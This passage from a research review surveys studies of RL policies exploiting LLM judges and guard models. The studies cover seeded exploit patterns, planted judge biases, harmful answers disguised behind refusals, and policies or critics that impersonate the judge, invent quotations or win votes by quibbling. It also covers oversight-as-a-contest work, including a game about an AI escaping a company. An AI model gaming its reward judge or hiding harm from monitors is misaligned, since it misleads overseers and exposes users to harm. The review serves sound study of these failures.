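The vulnerable judges passed 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems, so a pass was worth 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they passed 61% to 67%, so a pass was worth only 0.7 to 0.8.

A pattern's failures also affect training, so across many groups it becomes more common only if the judge passes it more often than the group as a whole. The claim of authority, with a 61% false-pass rate, is far above the group average on hard problems but at or below it on easy ones, where GRPO does not reinforce it or even discourages it. Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into a second score, which reached an AUC of 0.993. The comparison also helps explain why one of their four extra forecasts, for runs in which a rule blocked one pattern, was wrong. The pattern they expected to win had a false-pass rate of 30%, but the judge was already passing 26% of all responses, and the pattern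 never became more common.

In safety training, the counterpart of a hard problem is a dangerous request that the policy nearly always complies with.

### When one exploit replaces another

Exposure predicts only which exploit appears first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Each time, the later pattern had the higher false-pass rate. Once an exploit makes up most of every group, the group's pass rate rises to that of the exploit, and only a pattern that passes more often can still become more common. A policy can therefore start with the pattern it writes most often and later switch to the one the judge accepts most often, provided it still sometimes writes that second pattern.

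Blocking a known exploit may therefore achieve little. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the winning pattern. Another pattern took its place, and the first exploit appeared only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Exploitation without seeding

The main limitation of these results is that the patterns were seeded. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy fell into any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, exposure would have been below 0.03, and no pattern in the main runs took hold at an exposure below 1.92. Three control runs without seeded patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. At such a low exposure, the timing rule would predict the first exploit at around step 10,000, though that is far outside the range in which the rule was fitted. The policy was also small, and the problems all had whole-number answers.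 A larger policy might find exploits that nobody had listed.

Other policies have found such exploits unaided. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a judge with 1.5 billion parameters reviewed the answers it rejected. With an off-the-shelf judge, the rewards stayed close to the verdicts of GPT-4o, the reference judge. Fine-tuning the small judge raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But when the policy was trained with the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose sharply at around step 450 while GPT-4o's scores fell. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text.

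Surprisingly, the fine-tuned judge failed even though it was more accurate than the original. Lyu and colleagues tested both judges with the same starting policies and found that fine-tuning had made the judge much more lenient towards worthless answers. It accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

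Gupta and Joshi describe another case, from *AdvJudge-Zero*, of a policy learning to exploit its judge unaided. Five of ten repeats of a mathematics run collapsed, mostly into empty answers that became fixed within about 170 steps. The lack of exploitation in the unseeded controls is therefore reassuring only for the policy and length of training used in those controls.

### Planting a bias in a judge

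In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting, because a judge has many biases and nobody knows the true quality of each response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by using a test environment called CHERRL. One judge scores a response against a rubric, a list of things a good response should do. A second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds one chosen feature in the response. The policy receives the sum, but researchers can track each score separately.

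The experiments used Qwen3-4B as the policy and Qwen3.5-27B, which is too large to count as a small judge, for both judging roles. The four features were certain words, a fixed layout, phrases that bless the reader or wish them well, and praise of the response itself. Testing each feature on two tasks gave eight settings, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of them. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that in the first 60 steps, responses with the feature also tended to do well on the rubric. The last column shows the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same task.

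| Task | Feature with a bonus | Exploitation begins | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | Step 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | Step 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

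Training without any bonus raised the instruction benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the health benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six policies that exploited the bonus scored lower than this, and four scored below the untrained model.

Features that were correlated with good responses usually spread early. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward for real quality makes such a feature more frequent until it is common enough for the bonus to drive its growth. Six runs can't prove this, but the idea extends exposure, which treats propensity as fixed at the start, by explaining how a harmless habit that good responses share can become frequent first and turn into an exploit later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy hardly ever produced the feature in the two settings without exploitation.

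How fast an exploit spreads depends on how easily the policy can produce it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed layout 66% of the time and each of the other features at least 95% of the time. The layout also spread more slowly than the other features. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the high-scoring responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

### Exploits that look like good answers

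A developer who reads a few responses will notice empty answers and gibberish. Natural rubric judges also make subtler mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted these by kind in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either the closed GPT-4o-mini or the open GPT-OSS-120B checking each rubric item. They counted a credit as wrong only if three frontier models, used as reference judges, all rejected it.

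- In 36% of the wrong credits, the item asked for several things and the response supplied only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response never said, or said without the required support.
- In 29%, the response made a related point, or merely stayed on the topic, and the judge accepted that in place of the exact one.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. It did not grow this way with GPT-OSS-120B. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training, so the policy exploited the same few weaknesses more often. The medical policy's score on an outside health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, following the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had described.

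A policy can learn to exploit its judge through formatting alone. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a training run that went wrong during unrelated work on reward design. Qwen3-4B was learning to answer factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. The share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct on a separate set of questions changed little for about 400 steps, then rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred more.

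Su checked 150 responses from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of them as correct, but only 6.7% of the 150 contained the reference answer, and 85% of the responses marked correct did not contain it. The 31.3% is far lower than the rate on the training curve, and the post doesn't explain the difference. The policy had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and invented sections of background. Five repeat gradings of the same responses gave nearly the same total each time, so GPT-4o's verdicts weren't erratic.

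To test whether the layout was responsible, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to other models' responses without changing the answers. This raised those responses' scores by 7 to 13 points. The exploiting policy's responses gained 10 points on one set of questions and lost 4 on the other. When a different model did the reformatting, they lost a little on both. So even a large, closed judge can have an exploitable bias.

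The exploit appeared in only one of the 16 combinations of model and reward that Su tried. It did not recur with a much shorter grading prompt, but because it had appeared in only one of 16 runs, its absence could easily be due to chance.

No one had seeded this style. In the other runs, up to 22% of the answers to one set of questions already had headings, whereas only 19 answers in 174,760 were worthless. Apologies and disclaimers are probably closer to headings than to gibberish in how often they appear. A safety run might have 256 responses per step, 40% of them to harmful requests, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments. If 5% of those 102 responses to harmful requests comply behind a disclaimer, and the judge passes 40% of the ones that do, the exposure is 102 × 0.05 × 0.40, or about 2 per step. That is just above the lowest exposure at which Lyu and colleagues saw an exploit take hold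 in their main runs, although nobody knows whether the same threshold applies to safety judges. Training would favor the disclaimer only on requests where fewer than 40% of the policy's responses pass.

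## Does training against a guard model remove harm or hide it?

Training against a guard model or a similar judge removes a great deal of harm, even when measured by judges not used in training. Some harm survives in responses that the training judge passes, and in some runs this harm increased. In the closest test of this question, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tracked where harm remained. Most runs used Jev as the judge, and two Llama runs used WildGuard.

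### Confident misses

For each response, Jev returns the probability p that it is harmful, and on harmful prompts the policy's reward is 1 − p. Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, and Lee and colleagues call a verdict confident when this is at least 0.93. A harmful response with p at or below 0.07 is therefore a confident miss, and its reward is at least 0.93 out of 1.

The threshold comes from a common way to save money, in which developers accept a cheap judge's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. The stronger judge can't correct the cheap judge's confident misses because it never receives them.

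On 1,609 human-labeled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the stronger judge would then have to check 63% of all responses instead of 19.4%.

Small guard models have much the same weakness. With thresholds set so that each model was uncertain about 19.4% of responses, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard 33. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, each model would have shared three or four misses with Jev.

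### The four stages of validation

Lee and colleagues recommend checking a judge in four stages:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the judge's question. Then choose the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled examples are right. This gave 0.93 for Jev and 0.99 for WildGuard.
2. Run the judge on a larger labelled set to see whether it mostly misses harm or mostly raises false alarms.
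3. Train a policy and measure how much harm the judge confidently passes early and late in the run.
4. Ask people to label a sample of responses from the end of training.

When a judge is updated, researchers need to repeat the second and third stages and check that the old threshold still meets the rule. After Jev was updated, confident misses on the labelled set went from 30 to 29, so the update had not fixed the weakness. Switching to a different judge requires all four stages, though Lee and colleagues did not carry out the fourth for WildGuard. They fixed only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from the same experiments, so a run that meets those criteria has not passed an independent test.

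### Share and amount

Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard-8B and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, decided which responses in the third stage were harmful. For Qwen3Guard, only the label "unsafe" counted. Lee and colleagues then calculated two figures:

- the share, which is confident misses divided by all harmful responses;
- the amount, which is confident misses divided by all responses to harmful prompts.

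The two can move in opposite directions. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 responses to harmful prompts.

| | Early in training | Late, harm concentrates | Late, harm escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| Confident misses among them | 15 | 6 | 30 |
| Share | 15% | 20% | 33% |
| Amount | 1.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

In the middle case, there are fewer confident misses than before, but they make up a larger share of harmful responses because the others fell faster, from 85 to 24. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. The rising share alone can look like a policy learning to hide harm. They use the term escape for the last column, where the policy produces more harm that the judge passes even though total harm falls slightly.

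They compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. A run passes if the amount falls by a statistically significant margin, and a significant rise counts as escape. Runs with no significant change go to the human audit.

### Jev's probability as the reward

By Qwen3Guard's labels, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and seven of the falls were significant. By GPT-OSS-120B's labels, it fell in 10 of the 11. The share rose in most of the runs, so the usual pattern was concentration.

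The next table gives the amount for the main Llama runs, as a percentage of responses to harmful prompts. Each cell shows the early and late figures for two seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers). The WildGuard rows use WildGuard's own threshold, so their levels are not comparable with those in the other rows.

| Reward on harmful prompts | By Qwen3Guard | By GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
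| Jev's probability | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 0.70 → 0.44; 1.12 → 0.72 |
| The same, with a helpfulness term on other prompts | 1.25 → 0.47; 1.43 → 0.47 | 0.45 → 0.41; 0.84 → 0.45 |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 2.41 → 3.93; 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.42 → 1.98; 1.49 → 2.16 |
| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 → 0.21; 0.16 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01; 1.18 → 1.54 |

Confident misses became rarer even though they earn nearly full reward, probably in part because the policy learned to refuse more. A refusal replaces a missed harmful answer as easily as a detected one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also help. Suppose seven refusals in a group score 0.99 and a harmful answer that Jev confidently passes scores 0.94. The harmful answer's advantage is then −2.65. The division amplifies a small difference that points the right way, just as it amplified a judge's small biases earlier.

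### Why the 0/1 reward did worse

Two Llama runs kept Jev but gave a reward of 1 when p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Confidently passed harm, as labeled by Qwen3Guard, then rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, both significant increases. The attack success rate on HarmBench still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

Under the 0/1 reward, all eight responses in the group with seven refusals and one missed harmful answer score 1, so every advantage is zero. On harmful prompts, 92% of groups had no signal, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. The share under the probability reward is still high, presumably because Jev gives many plain refusals exactly the same probability. Early in training, rewards in the remaining groups varied about seven times as much under the 0/1 reward, which Lee and colleagues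 describe as an oversized signal. However, GRPO divides out that difference, so the groups without a signal seem the better explanation.

Groups without signal can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues also tried rewards in which GPT-4o-mini gave 0/1 verdicts, either on every response to a harmful prompt or only where Jev was uncertain. With verdicts on every response, 85% to 88% of groups had no signal under either policy, but the amount of harm rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, though neither change was significant. With verdicts only on uncertain cases, Llama had about as many groups without signal as it did with the plain probability reward, but the amount of harm still rose. Since nobody ran Jev's 0/1 reward on Qwen, its harmful effect may be partly specific to Llama.

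The rise may also come from a narrow set of prompts. When Lee and colleagues split the data afterwards, the increase under Qwen3Guard's labels was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, at 5.2 and 6.7 points. These prompts make up a tenth of the harmful prompts, and fewer than 60 of them fell in the early window. Under GPT-OSS-120B's labels, they showed no significant change.

### WildGuard as the reward

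The two WildGuard runs come closest to testing a small open judge, but their results depend on which reference judge's labels are used. Confidently passed harm stayed flat at around 0.2% under Qwen3Guard's labels. Under GPT-OSS-120B's labels, it rose in both seeds, and the rise in one of them, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant.

Most of the responses behind the rise open with a refusal and then supply what the user asked for, as one would expect if the judge treats an apology as a sign of safety. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such late responses unsafe. If Lee and colleagues had used Qwen3Guard alone as their reference, they would have missed the problem.

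Dividing the amount by the share gives the total rate of harmful responses. In the seed with the significant rise, GPT-OSS-120B's share rose from 9.7% to 66%, while the total fell from about 9.8% of responses to about 3.0%. Harm outside WildGuard's confident passes fell from roughly 8.8% of responses to 1.0%, while harm inside them doubled. Training against WildGuard removed most of the harm, but most of what remained was harm that WildGuard could not detect.

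No one has checked these responses by hand, and GPT-OSS-120B may be too strict about them. But results on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how useful a response would be to someone with harmful aims, support its judgments. After training, both WildGuard policies scored worse than the untrained model, at 0.046 and 0.031 compared with 0.018.

### Benchmarks and over-refusal

The table gives results at step 300 in percent, with the two seeds side by side. Like XSTest, OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, so refusals on either are errors. The last column gives the results of GPT-OSS-120B's comparison between the trained and untrained policies' answers to general instructions.

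| Policy and reward | HarmBench attacks that succeed | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Wins against the untrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 28.7 | 8.0 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 4.0 / 15.3 | 6.0 / 7.2 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| With helpfulness term | 1.7 / 3.3 | 6.8 / 8.0 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| Jev's 0/1 verdict | 16.3 / 16.7 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 9.0 / 24.0 | 27.5 / 33.9 |
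| WildGuard's probability | 4.0 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 59.1 / 19.6 | 40.3 / 45.2 |
| Qwen, untrained | 24.0 | 8.4 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 5.3 / 4.7 | 10.0 / 20.8 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
| With helpfulness term | 2.7 / 11.7 | 24.4 / 10.4 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

Without a helpfulness term, the reward on harmless prompts only discouraged refusals. The policies complied, but with much shorter answers. Llama's mean length fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283, and the answers usually lost to the untrained model's. The helpfulness term adds Jev's score, from 0 to 4, for how well a response fulfils the request. With this term, Llama beat its untrained version while still writing shorter answers, so longer answers can't explain the wins. Qwen recovered most of the answer quality it had lost.

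Over-refusal remained a problem, especially on Qwen, where one policy refused 76.9% of OR-Bench-Hard. It also varied widely. The two WildGuard policies differed only in random seed, but one refused 59.1% of that benchmark and the other 19.6%.

Results also varied within single runs. In one run where GPT-4o-mini supplied the verdicts, the HarmBench success rate was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300. In one run with Jev's probability, the rate rose from 1.3% to 15.3% in the last 100 steps. These changes are larger than many of the differences between rewards in the table.

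The significance tests don't account for variation between training runs, because Lee and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the prompts within a run, which measures only the effect of the choice of prompts. A fall in all 11 runs is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison between the probability reward and the 0/1 reward includes only two runs with the 0/1 reward, and the WildGuard finding is based on one significant rise.

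### What people made of the confident misses

For the human audit, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of these 60 (13.3%, interval 5.0% to 23.3%), including two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe.

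Reference judges therefore overstated confidently passed harm by a factor of seven to nine in these runs. By Qwen3Guard's labels, such harm made up just over 1% of responses late in training. If only one in nine of those responses is harmful, the real figure is closer to 0.1%. Jev and Qwen3Guard may both have missed about as much again, since two of the 98 responses that both had labeled safe were harmful by the final label. With counts this low, both estimates could easily be several times too high or too low.

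The annotators often disagreed with each other, too. Their kappa was 0.21, well below the range usually called moderate. When they disagreed, the final label came from one designated annotator. Counting a response as harmful if either annotator said so raises the harmful share from 13.3% to 33.3%.

Ten confidently passed responses had a final label of "harmful". GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and the two frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one, the same one. None of the ten had been labelled harmful by both annotators, so on most of them the frontier models may have agreed with an annotator who didn't consider the response harmful. The result is better evidence that these cases are ambiguous than that strong judges can't recognise harm.

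The audit also can't show whether the 0/1 reward or WildGuard led to more real harm, because it covers neither reward. It samples only the end of training, so it can't show a change over time.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

An obvious remedy is to hand difficult cases to a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a version of this for general training. A small preference model compares pairs of responses, and a strong model takes over whenever the small one's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The training software then computes advantages from both models' verdicts.

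Lee and colleagues tested a simpler form, in which GPT-4o-mini gave a 0/1 verdict whenever Jev's confidence was below 0.93. On Llama, this did not clearly improve safety over Jev alone, and refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose to 49.7% and 39.3%. Among the uncertain responses in the audit, GPT-4o-mini caught seven of the nine that were harmful by the human label but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones, which may explain these results. GPT-5.6-sol caught eight and flagged 25.8%, so a stronger delegate would probably cause less over-refusal.

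No delegate can help with confident misses under this arrangement. When GPT-4o-mini scored these misses afterwards, it caught 23% to 65% of those a reference judge had identified, depending on the run, but none of the ten from the human audit.

### Self-play with WildGuard

A larger body of evidence on open guard models comes from self-play, in which a model learns to resist attacks it writes itself. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Self-RedTeam. The game is much like the one Yu and colleagues used, except that a single model plays both attacker and defender. WildGuard labels the rewritten prompt, and it labels the answer for harmfulness and refusal. The defender gains points for safe answers and for refusing only harmful prompts, and the attacker gains whatever the defender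 loses.

Self-RedTeam uses 0/1 labels, which did badly in Lee and colleagues' Llama runs. But it compares each reward with all rewards for the same role in the batch, instead of using GRPO, so a prompt can still give a signal when every answer to it would pass.

The attacker can also exploit the guard model, so it needs an extra rule. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that an attacker rewarded only by Qwen3Guard's verdict can learn to elicit answers that score as unsafe but have drifted from the original request. The paper's method gives the attacker no reward unless the rewritten prompt stays close in meaning to the original. Self-RedTeam rewards the attacker for keeping harmful prompts harmful and harmless ones harmless.

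Liu and colleagues argue that their defenders' gains are not an artefact of WildGuard, and offer three pieces of evidence:

- A defender trained with Qwen3Guard instead did slightly better on 8 of 11 safety measures, even with WildGuard as the evaluator. If training had mainly taught defenders to exploit their own judge, the WildGuard-trained one should have looked better.
- Judges not used in training also found improvement. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of one automated attack method, PAIR, fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, and that of another, AutoDAN, fell from 55.5% to 33.6%. In multi-turn attacks scored by GPT-4o, it fell only from 88% to 80%, or from 44 to 40 of the 50 behaviours tested.
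- The defenders improved on benchmarks whose prompts have fixed labels.

The second is the strongest. The first can't rule out weaknesses that the two guard models share. Such shared weaknesses are likely among guard models in general, given Lee and colleagues' overlap figures. The third is weak because a fixed label describes only the prompt, so a classifier still has to decide what the response did.

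Two other teams have rescored Self-RedTeam's released Qwen2.5-7B model. *MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) used Qwen3Guard, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) used GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful prompts that succeeded before and after training.

| Benchmark | Original figures | Rescored by Qwen3Guard | Rescored by GPT-4o |
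|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 36.5 → 25.5 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 70.1 → 44.2 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 36.3 → 23.7 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 32.7 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

By every evaluator's scoring, training removed 30% to 47% of the successful attacks on the first three benchmarks, so the guard model's reward did make the policy safer there. The reductions measured with GPT-4o were about as large as the original ones. Neither rescoring showed any real improvement on DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules. The original figures are averages over three runs, so the released model may come from one of the less successful runs.

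Training against a guard model may cause more over-refusal than Liu and colleagues reported. Their Llama defender still answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. When Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with the published code, it answered 72.8%, down from 98.8% before training.

Paulus and colleagues also give an example of a misleading training reward, though with judges of 32 and 70 billion parameters. In their method, a judge picks the better of two responses. When the judge scored each response separately instead, the reward curves looked better, but HarmBench attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time rather than 4.7%, as judged by GPT-4o. Because the two curves came from different ways of judging, comparing them revealed little about safety.

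### When the guard model also grades the result

Wen and colleagues trained defenders against a separate attacker, with Qwen3Guard as both the reward and the main evaluator. They also had GPT-4o score the harm in responses to HarmBench's 320 undisguised harmful prompts from 0 to 5, counting only a 5 as a successful attack. Measured this way, the gains were much smaller. The table also includes the Self-RedTeam models that they rescored on the same prompts.

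| Policy | Reward during training | Attack success by Qwen3Guard | Attack success by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3Guard | 25.0 → 1.9 | 25.6 → 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3Guard | 9.4 → 0.6 | 17.8 → 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3Guard | 9.4 → 0.0 | 26.7 → 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuard | 25.0 → 4.7 | 25.6 → 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | WildGuard | 9.4 → 0.6 | 17.8 → 11.3 |

Training against Qwen3Guard removed at least 92% of the harm as measured by Qwen3Guard itself, but between 37% and 65% as measured by GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's finer and more rigorous scoring. That explanation fits the Llama row, where GPT-4o found far more harm even before training. It fits the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model less well, because the two judges' scores for that model were almost identical before training and differed only afterwards.

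The gap does not seem to come only from defenders learning to exploit Qwen3Guard, since it is just as wide for the two models that were trained against WildGuard and never received a reward from Qwen3Guard. A policy trained against one guard model can evidently produce responses that another guard model passes and GPT-4o does not, so a second guard model is a poor check on the first.

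## Does exploitation get worse when the policy is more capable than its judge?

A policy exploits a weak judge faster and more thoroughly than a strong one. It is much less clear whether a more capable policy also exploits the same judge more. In most safety experiments with open guard models, the policy was about as large as the guard model. A developer who keeps one guard model for several generations of policy will soon be training policies larger than the guard model, which most of these experiments did not test.

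*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) separates two explanations of exploitation. In the gap account, exploitation depends on how capable the policy is compared with its judge. In the judge account, it depends on how well the judge tells good responses from bad ones, however capable the policy is. If the gap account is right, a judge that works well today will fail against a stronger policy, so developers must upgrade the two together. If the judge account is right, they can keep an accurate judge for longer.

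The table gives each account's prediction for how much exploitation occurs after a change to one or both models.

| Change | Gap account | Judge account |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge, same policy | More | More |
| Stronger policy, same judge | More | About the same |
| Both stronger by the same amount | About the same | Less |

Weakening the judge is the easiest experiment to run, but it can't tell the accounts apart.

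### Oversight as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gap account as a formula. In its experiments, language models played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program. The other two were Mafia, the party game, and Wargames, a simulation in which an AI tries to escape from a company.

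Each model received one rating as an overseer, E_G, and another as an opponent, E_H, on the Elo scale used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Against an opponent rated 200 points higher, the overseer wins 24% of the time, and against one rated 400 points higher, 9%.

These ratings measure skill at a single game. Engels and colleagues compared them with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chat models, as a measure of general capability. If capability improves performance in both roles equally, the result depends only on the capability gap between the two models. If it improves performance in one role faster, the result also depends on the overseer's own capability.

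Debate and Wargames fit the judge account better. In both games, more capable overseers won more often, but more capable opponents did hardly any better than weak ones. In Mafia, both roles improved with capability, but overseers improved faster. Backdoor Code was the only game where opponents gained more from capability than overseers did, because more capable models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Reviewers found these working backdoors no harder to spot than those written by weaker models.

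Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general capability: 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These figures assume the best possible chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model. A judge who guesses wins half of all debates, so 51.7% is barely better than no oversight. But the opponents in these games only followed prompts, whereas a policy trains against a particular overseer for hundreds of steps.

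### A weaker judge with the same policy

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a policy against a weaker judge. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both are closed models. The policy attempted competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct, without seeing a reference answer. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

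The reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less informative, as measured by Kenton and colleagues with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance. The policy had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

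The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this version sooner. Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem that worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. In their experiment, however, weakening the judge both widened that gap and made the judge less accurate, so either change could explain the earlier exploitation. They didn't train a stronger or weaker policy against the same judge.

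They also found that exploits carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. A policy trained on true labels earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, while a policy trained on the judge's votes earned nearly the same reward on both. They suggest this is because a trick that fools the judge may work on any problem, whereas skills tend to be specific to certain problems. If so, a few exploitable prompts in the training set could affect the policy's behaviour on many others.

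### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues' remedy uses the policy's own ability to help the judge. The same model acts as a generator, which solves the problem, and a critic, which argues against the solution. The judge reads both before voting. The two rewards sum to 1, so six favourable votes out of eight give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

With the critic, peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on true labels reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which is more useful when there are no labels for deciding when to stop training. Some of this stability may come from slower training, since the runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solutions.

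The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains it. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, kept the game balanced, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. The limits also didn't make the critic honest. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded, and it sometimes won votes by quibbling over the wording of the problem.

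The critic invented quotations and errors when facing the weakened judge, which often accepted them. Letting the generator write a rebuttal helped, and the weakened judge then led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critic alone. The rebuttal did not help the standard judge. A rebuttal can therefore partly make up for a weaker judge, even though the generator's rebuttals were full of capital letters and accusations.

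In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic using true labels. The critic readily learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. Either way, a weak judge can slow training even when the policy could recognise the right answer.

Simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and critics that weren't trained alongside the generator did not help. The evidence for debate is mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a parallel study by Wells and others on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but exploitation got worse as the critic learned to make spurious objections.

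### Similar gaps, different judges

Wang's experiments can in principle separate the two accounts. The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of grade-school mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. The judges were eight open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which were asked whether a solution's final answer was correct without being shown a reference answer. The reward was the judge's probability of "yes", rescaled. Wang ran GRPO without a KL penalty on 12 pairings of policy and judge, two to four times each.

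For each pairing, Wang set a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, and then tracked how many wrong answers passed it. The depth of exploitation is

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers accepted before training and F is the share accepted now. If that share rises from 16% to 47%, h is 0.31/0.84 = 0.37. At h = 1, the judge accepts every wrong answer.

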